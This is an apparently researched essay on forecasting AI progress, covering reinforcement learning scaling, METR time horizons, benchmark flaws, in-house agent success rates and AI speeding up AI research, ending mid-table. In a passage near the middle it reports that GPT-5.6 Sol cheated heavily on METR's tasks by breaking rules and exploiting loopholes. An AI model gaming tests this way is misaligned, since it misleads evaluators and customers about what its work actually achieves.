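A scaling law for reinforcement learning also has to account for the quality of the pretrained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, of up to 1 billion parameters, on human chess games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A language model trained on maths text showed the same pattern.

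As the total budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. If this holds for commercial models, a pretraining law still supplies part of the forecast. But chess puzzles have one correct move at each step and a program that can check it, so the 32% is no guide to what a company should spend. Most of the runs were too short to show a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines.

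*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports longer extrapolations outside language models, over a factor of up to 100, for programs that learn to play a computer game. The average game score didn't improve smoothly, so the forecasts had to use a rating like the Elo ratings of chess players.

### Gains that don't add up

A forecaster who adds the estimated gain from reinforcement learning to the estimated gain from using more computation on each answer can count some of the same improvement twice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning usually raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used fewer distinct methods on each question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24 before training. It had become better at the methods it used most and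 less likely to try an unusual one that would have worked.

Training can also raise the success rate over many attempts. On a planning puzzle that the original model almost never solved, training on maths raised success in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues' larger chess models, however, gained little or nothing when they had 16 attempts at each puzzle. A developer that plans to sample many answers and check them should directly forecast the success rate for that number of attempts.

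### What the gains cost

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that OpenAI's two o1 charts, which omit the compute figures, each cover a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, using more compute to answer questions raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. More reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so its line is about half as steep. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

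Small changes in the slope change that number a lot. A line drawn through exactly 33% and 66% would give a factor of about 4,000. But a later OpenAI chart gives the estimate some support by showing the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

Ord thinks these gains took little extra compute only because companies had been using almost none for reinforcement learning. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows how a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total.

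| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Total after a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about equal amounts for the two. Ord expected that other companies might manage one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. After that, he argued, most progress would have to come from longer reasoning, which a company pays for with every answer.

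Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that spending more on answers is often more efficient than spending more on reinforcement learning, and that much of the benefit of this training comes from models learning to use longer reasoning. But it disputes how long the cost of longer reasoning lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs \$50,000 when a model first manages it would cost \$500 two years later.

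Epoch AI also doubts Ord's factor of 10,000, because it rests on a few points from charts without numbers and because training methods improve. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best training recipe as with a standard one, though at much smaller scales than o1. If the slope doubled, the factor would fall to 100.

Ord's account largely describes firms that want a new ability as soon as it exists, while Epoch AI's largely describes firms that can wait a year. Epoch AI admits that the estimate of falling costs is weakened by its reliance on benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well. Those models tend to be more brittle in other uses. Ord's broader forecast looks worse than his arithmetic, because he thought pretraining had stalled and OpenAI's published losses suggest that it picked up again.

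Reasoning can get shorter during training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training that rewards correct answers but penalises long reasoning. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again to solve more of them. A forecaster who extended the early trend in reasoning length would have overestimated the cost of running the model.

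### A law that nobody has published

Patel interviewed Amodei again in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He pointed out that three years earlier there had been public curves of loss over many orders of magnitude of compute. For reinforcement learning, he said, "there's no publicly known scaling law". Amodei replied that other companies had published results in which scores on maths contests rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same across "a wide variety of RL tasks".

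Patel was not quite right, since Khatri and colleagues had published their curve four months earlier. But that curve covered mainly maths problems, and nobody had shown that it applied to commercial models or to office work. Amodei gave no curve, list of tasks or range of compute, so outsiders can't test his claim or forecast from it.

He also said that the results fit a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, which he calls the "Big Blob of Compute". Under this hypothesis, clever methods matter little, and progress depends on a few things, including compute, the amount and breadth of data, and an objective that keeps working at scale. Predicting text is one such objective and reinforcement learning is another. The hypothesis has held up well, but it is too broad to use for forecasting, because it would have fitted equally well if pretraining had kept supplying most of the gains.

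Patel also asked why companies build training tasks around particular programs such as Excel and Slack if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the aim is breadth. Models generalised poorly when trained on a narrow set of stories, as GPT-1 was, and better when GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web text. He expects the same improvement as reinforcement learning moves from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said that training models on tasks a program can check is already helping them with tasks it can't check.

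A curve for maths contests is useful to the developer of the invoice checker only if the gains carry over to checking invoices. Cheng and colleagues gave two different models the same maths training, and on many tasks outside maths one model improved while the other got worse. Both models were small and the training covered a single subject, so the results are weak evidence about the much broader training that Amodei described.

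Meta published some of the missing evidence in April. Its charts for Muse Spark show success on the training tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and accuracy rising smoothly on tasks the model had not seen. But Meta gave no fitted constants, so nobody else can extend the lines. For language models, the public tests support extending a reinforcement learning curve by a factor of two or three in compute, while the companies have been increasing that compute about tenfold from one model to the next.

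## From benchmark scores to useful work

A forecaster who can predict a model's benchmark score still doesn't know how much of a person's job the model could do. Most benchmark questions are short, while a single task at work can take hours. The research organisation METR tests models on tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time. It then reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

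### Timing tasks with people

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR assigns each task the time that a skilled person needs for it. It then runs the model on every task, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of $t$, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor.

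A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half the tasks of that length and solves some that are much longer, so Epoch AI's summary misdescribes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. The model may also finish a two-hour task, or give up on it, within minutes.

On the original suite, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls Time Horizon 1.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers fix the whole curve. At 80% success the odds of failure are 1 to 4, so $(27/289)^{k} = 1/4$, and

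$$k = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} = 0.585.$$

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by $2^{0.585}$, or 1.5. At 99% success the odds of failure are 1 to 99, which the curve reaches at a task length of $289 \times 99^{-1/0.585} = 0.11$ minutes, or about 7 seconds.

### What a job demands

The 7-second figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement. To confirm 99% success on very short tasks, METR would need hundreds of attempts and almost no mistakes in its tasks or scoring, because one broken task in a hundred would account for the full 1% of failures allowed.

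Another plausible curve gives very different results. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* examines whether an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. If it does, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. One failure would spoil the whole task, just as one wrong token spoils a 30-token answer in the section on benchmark scores. The table gives the longest task Opus 4.5 could do at each success rate under the two curves, if both pass through its 50% horizon.

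| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Constant chance of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 95% | 2 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

The two curves differ by a factor of more than 30 at 99%. METR's value at 80% is far below what a constant failure rate predicts, so the simple half-life model doesn't fit Opus 4.5 well. One likely reason is that the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to its difficulty for models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that models fail at some tasks people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly do others that would take people an extremely long time.

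An 80% success rate, like an average benchmark score, is weak evidence of how well a model will do any one job. A model with that rate on 27-minute tasks might always succeed at four kinds of task and always fail at a fifth.

On either curve, though, the reliability a job requires changes the forecast by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a person needs 3 minutes to check an invoice, and Opus 4.5 does as well on invoices as on METR's tasks of the same length. On the logistic curve it would succeed about 93.5% of the time, so it would get about 65 of every 1,000 invoices wrong. That is probably unacceptable if the software pays the bills without review.

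A much lower success rate can be enough if someone can check the work quickly. Suppose a programming task takes a person 4 hours, and the person can tell in 20 minutes whether an agent has done it properly. If the agent succeeds half the time, the person spends 20 minutes checking each task and 4 hours doing each one the agent failed, an average of 2 hours 20 minutes per task. The agent saves time as long as it succeeds more than about 8% of the time. A forecaster of useful work therefore has to consider how serious mistakes are and how easily people can spot them before choosing a horizon.

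### Running out of long tasks

By 2026 the best models were solving so many of METR's tasks that the suite could no longer measure their abilities well. METR (2026) responded in January with a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. Most re-estimated time horizons stayed within the earlier margins of error. But in March METR (2026) reported that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the fit had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

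The shallow slope of the curve explains some of this sensitivity. On the Opus 4.5 curve, the horizon doubles when success at a given task length rises from 50% to 60%. If a suite had only ten tasks near that length, one extra success would suggest such a rise, although results on the shorter tasks would keep the fitted curve from moving quite that far. METR estimates a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a wide margin of error, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in spring 2026. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

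Researchers who reanalysed METR's data have also questioned the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits the data with new statistical models. Its baseline is a version of METR's method that gives every AI model the same slope, which makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. Forecasters can't use this version to learn whether newer models are becoming more reliable in any way beyond the lengthening of the horizon, because the common slope rules that out. The paper also quotes a comparison between METR's chart and the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The comparison is generous to METR's chart, since carbon dioxide is measured in a physical unit and its measurement doesn't depend on a limited supply of test questions.

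OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June 2026. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. The model's result depends enormously on whether those attempts are counted as failures.

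| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

Leaving the attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks. According to R&D World, the interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

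For useful work, the usual rule is the most sensible of the three, because a customer who asks for a working program gains nothing from one that passes the tests without working. But 11.3 hours may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved tasks honestly if the loopholes it used had been closed. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, although the post was not flattering.

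### Broken and leaked questions

Even a simple percentage score can be wrong near the top of a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair 500 real faults in open-source software and runs tests to check the repairs. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that repaired every fault correctly might score only about 84%.

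The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which pushes scores up, while the faulty tests push them down. A rise from 80% to 90% could therefore come from better programming or from having memorized the particular answers that faulty tests accept, and someone extending the trend can't tell which from the score.

### What the developers see in their own work

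Companies can avoid some of these problems by looking at the tasks their own staff give to agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to do a job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave the first detailed month-by-month figures of this kind. Between January and July, agents generally succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

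OpenAI's method differs from METR's in almost every respect. Researchers chose the tasks in the course of their work, and an AI classifier judged afterwards whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take, whereas METR's are based on how long people actually took. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

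OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) reports how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

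OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). For example, if researchers split their requests equally between monitoring and serving code, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they learned to send 70% monitoring and 30% serving code, it would rise to 63% without any improvement in the model. Delegating harder tasks can also hide progress by holding down the success rate while the agents improve. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

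In October, Google published a safety report with its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. The report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although agents are automating parts of it. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Argon solved only about half the problems in an internal test.

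AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's working code, but people still had to edit about 88% of the changes to it. Staff handed 11.9% of changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. A forecaster who knew only the 75% figure would greatly overestimate how much of the work Google could leave to agents.

### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes upward corrections for ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers and for faults in the agents' tools, which he says don't change his conclusions much.

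Naam's benchmark figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Among models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five additional ECI points. Naam extends this relation to newer models and gets horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples imply horizons of about 9 hours and 6 hours. The benchmark side of his comparison is therefore a forecast, and both horizons exceed the 4 hours at 80% success that he gives for Claude Mythos Preview.

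A second difficulty is that the time estimates may not assume the same kind of worker. METR's task lengths reflect generally skilled people, and a specialist who already knows the code can be much faster. Naam estimates this difference at up to tenfold and correctly says it can't fully explain gaps of 33 or 41 times. But a full tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to factors of about three and four, or roughly two doublings of the horizon. OpenAI's post describes its times only as what "a human" would take, so it is unclear how much of the correction applies.

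The choice of 80% also matters. The table below is based on a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through OpenAI's two published groups of tasks, with each group placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
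| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 min | 16 min |

The horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months at 50% success, but only 1.3-fold at 80%. This fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success has been growing much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict, although progress at 50% success was rapid.

The 80% row is also much less certain, because it lies far outside the range of the two groups. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would rise only to 2 hours 21 minutes, but the 80% horizon would jump to 28 minutes. It matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. His estimate may be more reliable if it draws on OpenAI's data for shorter tasks.

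The gap between benchmark and workplace looks smaller at 50% success. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours, with cheating counted as failure, is about five times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data. OpenAI's researchers had newer models by then, so a like-for-like gap would probably be larger, but those models have no reliable horizon to compare.

Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate performance on ordinary research tasks. His explanation is also sound, because METR's tasks all have results that a program can score, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The factors of 33 and 41 are much less well supported, since they combine an extrapolated benchmark horizon with workplace times that nobody measured directly.

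Agents with a short horizon at 80% success can still be useful. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another internal survey, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The respondents help build the product, so their opinions may be too favourable. But the earlier example of 20-minute checks shows why someone might value an agent that fails half the time.

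### Work that nobody can score automatically

OpenAI's success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they are also weak evidence about open-ended work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a small test of such work, run by a team based mainly at Princeton. The team took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of credit and computing power to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts.

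The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats and carried on. Both agents stopped with more than half of their credit unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. A benchmark with a fixed answer would not have exposed most of these failings. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate.

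The developer of the invoice checker has an easier task, because its customers have old invoices with known answers. If a model checks a random sample of 300 without a mistake, the developer can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar invoices is below 1%. By repeating the test on each new model, the developer could also track the trend in the one ability it intends to sell.

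## Putting a date on a capability

A scaling law has no time axis, so a developer can use it to predict what a training run would achieve but not when anyone will be able to afford that run. To forecast when a model will check a firm's invoices unaided, a forecaster must also estimate how fast training compute will grow, how fast better methods will reduce the compute needed for the same result, and how much combined progress in compute and methods the task requires.

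### From effective compute to years

Forecasters often combine the first two into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If compute grows by a factor of $c$ each year and algorithms improve by a factor of $a$, an ability that needs $M$ times today's effective compute is

$$T = \frac{\ln M}{\ln c + \ln a}$$

years away. Suppose the invoice checker needs 1,000 times as much, and compute grows fivefold a year, as it did in the largest training runs when Epoch AI wrote about GPT-5. Growth in compute alone would take 4.3 years to get there. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15 times a year and the wait falls to 2.6 years. If they improve 16-fold, it falls to 1.6.

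The 1,000 is usually the least certain of the three numbers, so the table gives the wait in years if the true threshold is ten times lower or higher. It also includes a case in which compute grows half as fast.

| Effective compute needed | Compute 5 times a year, algorithms 3 times | Compute 5 times, algorithms 16 times | Compute 2.5 times, algorithms 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
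| 1,000 times | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 times | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

With compute growing fivefold, the forecast ranges from about 1 to 3.4 years. That range is narrow for a threshold that varies by a factor of 100, because when compute grows quickly, a large error in compute causes only a modest error in time. If compute grows 15-fold a year, a threshold set ten times too low makes the forecast about ten months too early.

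Forecasters often can't estimate the threshold even to within a factor of ten, though. GPT-3 and LaMDA began to solve the same short sums at levels of training compute that differed by a factor of five, even though researchers already had a test for that skill. Thresholds also fall when developers improve post-training or let models reason for longer.

The last column of the table may be the realistic one. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only while other companies hold most of it. If a company starts with 10% of the world's AI compute and increases its compute fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year and reaches 80% after three years, after which it can hardly grow faster than the total. Speeding up the total would be hard because capital spending on AI is already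 approaching \$1 trillion a year.

A forecaster should also say whether the date refers to a finished model or a released one. Anthropic finished training a model code-named Model 2 in July 2026 and still hadn't released it in early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers measure algorithmic progress indirectly, by choosing a level of performance and working out how much less compute newer methods need to reach it. Epoch AI warns that the existing estimates depend on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change an estimate by close to a factor of ten. The estimates of 3 and 16 times a year differ by a factor of about five, well within that margin.

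The disagreement is partly about what to include. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better training text rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han measured gains between 2019 and 2025 that work out at about 1.2 times a year for better recipes alone, and about 1.9 times a year for recipes and text together if the two multiply.

Both rates are well below 3, and the small size of the experiments may be one reason. Some innovations help large models much more than small ones. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for the mixture of experts. It might make a run 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOP and four times as efficient at $10^{25}$, so a researcher who tested it only on the small run would dismiss it.

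Davidson also shows how two valid measurements of the same year's efficiency gain can differ. In his example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had held compute constant and used the new methods on only $10^{25}$ FLOP, the old methods would have needed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match the result, which is a gain of 2.5 times.

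The higher figure applies while compute keeps tripling, and the lower one if compute stops growing. A slowdown in compute would delay an ability by more than the table above suggests, because algorithms would also improve more slowly.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Magic claims a 50-fold saving over DeepSeek's recipe, which no forecaster could have predicted. If the saving held for larger models, it would equal almost a year and a half of growth at 15 times a year.

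### Extending a trend instead

A forecaster can skip all these inputs and extrapolate a measure of capability over time. Single benchmarks are poor for this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained in 2025 that models master each test too quickly for anyone to draw a long trend line through the scores, and that tests hard enough for the models of 2027 didn't exist yet. METR's time horizon avoids the problem by putting tasks that take people from a second to eight hours on one scale.

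The ECI combines benchmarks differently, using the results of models that have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one to work out how the tests compare. Epoch AI can then score models on a single scale even if they never took the same test. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before.

An ECI point means nothing to a customer, so forecasters convert points into other measures, such as the 80% time horizon. Naam assumes that this horizon doubles with every five points, so a gain of 15 points a year would double it every four months.

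Either trend depends on how far back the data goes. In fits to METR's data, the 50% horizon doubles every 89 days for models since 2024 and every 131 days for models since 2023. If the fit includes the early models, doubling can take as long as 207 days. In spring 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. A model would reach that horizon in ten months at 89 days per doubling, or in almost two years at 207 days.

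The short window is right if whatever sped up progress in 2024 is still at work, but the long one is safer if that was a temporary burst. More data won't settle which to use. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes facing this choice early in 2025. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one, so those forecasts were too slow.

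He also misjudged low scores. He now thinks of a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks trivial. A forecaster who assumes a gain of two points a year will expect a score of 10% to reach 12% the next year, when the trend points to 20%.

### Where the line bends

No exponential trend can go on forever, so critics of AI forecasts are right in principle when they say that the line will turn out to be the lower half of an S-curve. But, as with the reinforcement learning curves, a forecaster can hardly recognise an S-curve until it gets close to its ceiling. Suppose the time horizon is heading for a ceiling of 160 hours. When a pure exponential would be at 16 hours, the S-curve would be at 14.5, a difference far smaller than METR's margins of error. The exponential would be double the S-curve only when it reached 160 hours.

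In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and concluded that the trend would probably flatten. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released landed above their curve. The post compares this to official forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that installations would level off, even as installations kept growing at the same rate.

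One failed forecast shows that the Wharton team's timing was wrong, but not that there is no ceiling. Forecasting when growth will slow requires knowing what will slow it, as an epidemiologist knows roughly how many people are left to infect. For AI, the best candidate is the supply of compute, which gives an approximate date. The supply of new ideas and training data is much harder to estimate.

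For people who distrust all such models, Astral Codex Ten suggests a default of expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that is $A$ years old has an $A/(A+t)$ chance of lasting another $t$ years. If the scaling trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the chance that it ends within two more years is 22%. But the answer depends on the starting date, so the rule doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know which one to use. If the trend that matters is the faster one that began in 2024, it was only two years old in 2026, and the chance rises to 50%.

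### When AI speeds up the research

The trend could also bend upward, because the growth rates in the formula will rise if AI models help researchers build better models. Until autumn 2026, most of the evidence on this came from the companies. Anthropic estimated that its engineers were writing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and 130 of its research staff reported a median gain in output of about four times in a March poll. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. Ryan Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

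METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

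METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted, according to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Outsiders can partly check the doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and otherwise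 the old pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on three models that outsiders could not test.

METR itself gives several reasons why the estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress may have been slower on messier work. The earlier period may have been unusually slow. AP reports that Anthropic may also have understated its past progress, which would make the latest year look better by comparison.

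### What a doubling implies

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Effective compute grows when training compute increases or algorithms improve. If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. In the earlier example, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Doubling that pace means achieving two years of growth in one, or a factor of 225. Training compute still contributes a factor of 5, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of 45, which is 3.5 times their old rate on a logarithmic scale. With the 16-fold baseline, the same calculation gives 2.6.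 Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so algorithmic progress doesn't speed up in proportion to their labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

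Anthropic's staff reported a roughly 12-fold gain in informal polls that October. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure of 10, but the match is weak confirmation because her figure rests on a chain of rough assumptions and METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

Her argument also assumes that Anthropic didn't greatly increase the compute it uses for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments draw on a separate budget. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has every reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to under half. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

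$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave AI with about 44%.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reach a similar view. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, but they don't settle how much AI contributed. Tadepalli's objection is more useful for dating a capability because it shows what would have to continue for the acceleration to last. Better models make researchers faster at little extra cost, but a larger budget for experiments requires more chips, and Anthropic can't increase its share of the world's chips indefinitely.

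The same issue decides whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Forecasters estimate this with a ratio that Davidson writes as

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}.$$

If AI does the research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner when $r$ is above 1, and progress slows down when $r$ is below 1. Suppose a company's research inputs triple in a year. Davidson's two measurements of algorithmic progress, 3.3 and 2.5 times, then give $r = 1.1$ and $r = 0.8$. If the company had overlooked some of its compute for experiments and inputs had quadrupled, even the higher measurement would give only 0.9. Davidson expects the difference between the two measurements to be small in practice, because he guesses that companies compare methods every few months, before compute has grown much, but no company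 has published the numbers needed to check.

### AI Futures brings its dates forward

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group afterwards moved its forecasts to later dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought them forward again in November 2026, mainly because of METR's report.

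They estimate that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times, which is roughly 80% of the gain from a 1.9-fold speed-up. That is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive member of the team had given this less than a 4% chance. If nobody deliberately slows down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The table shows how they reached these estimates.

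| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
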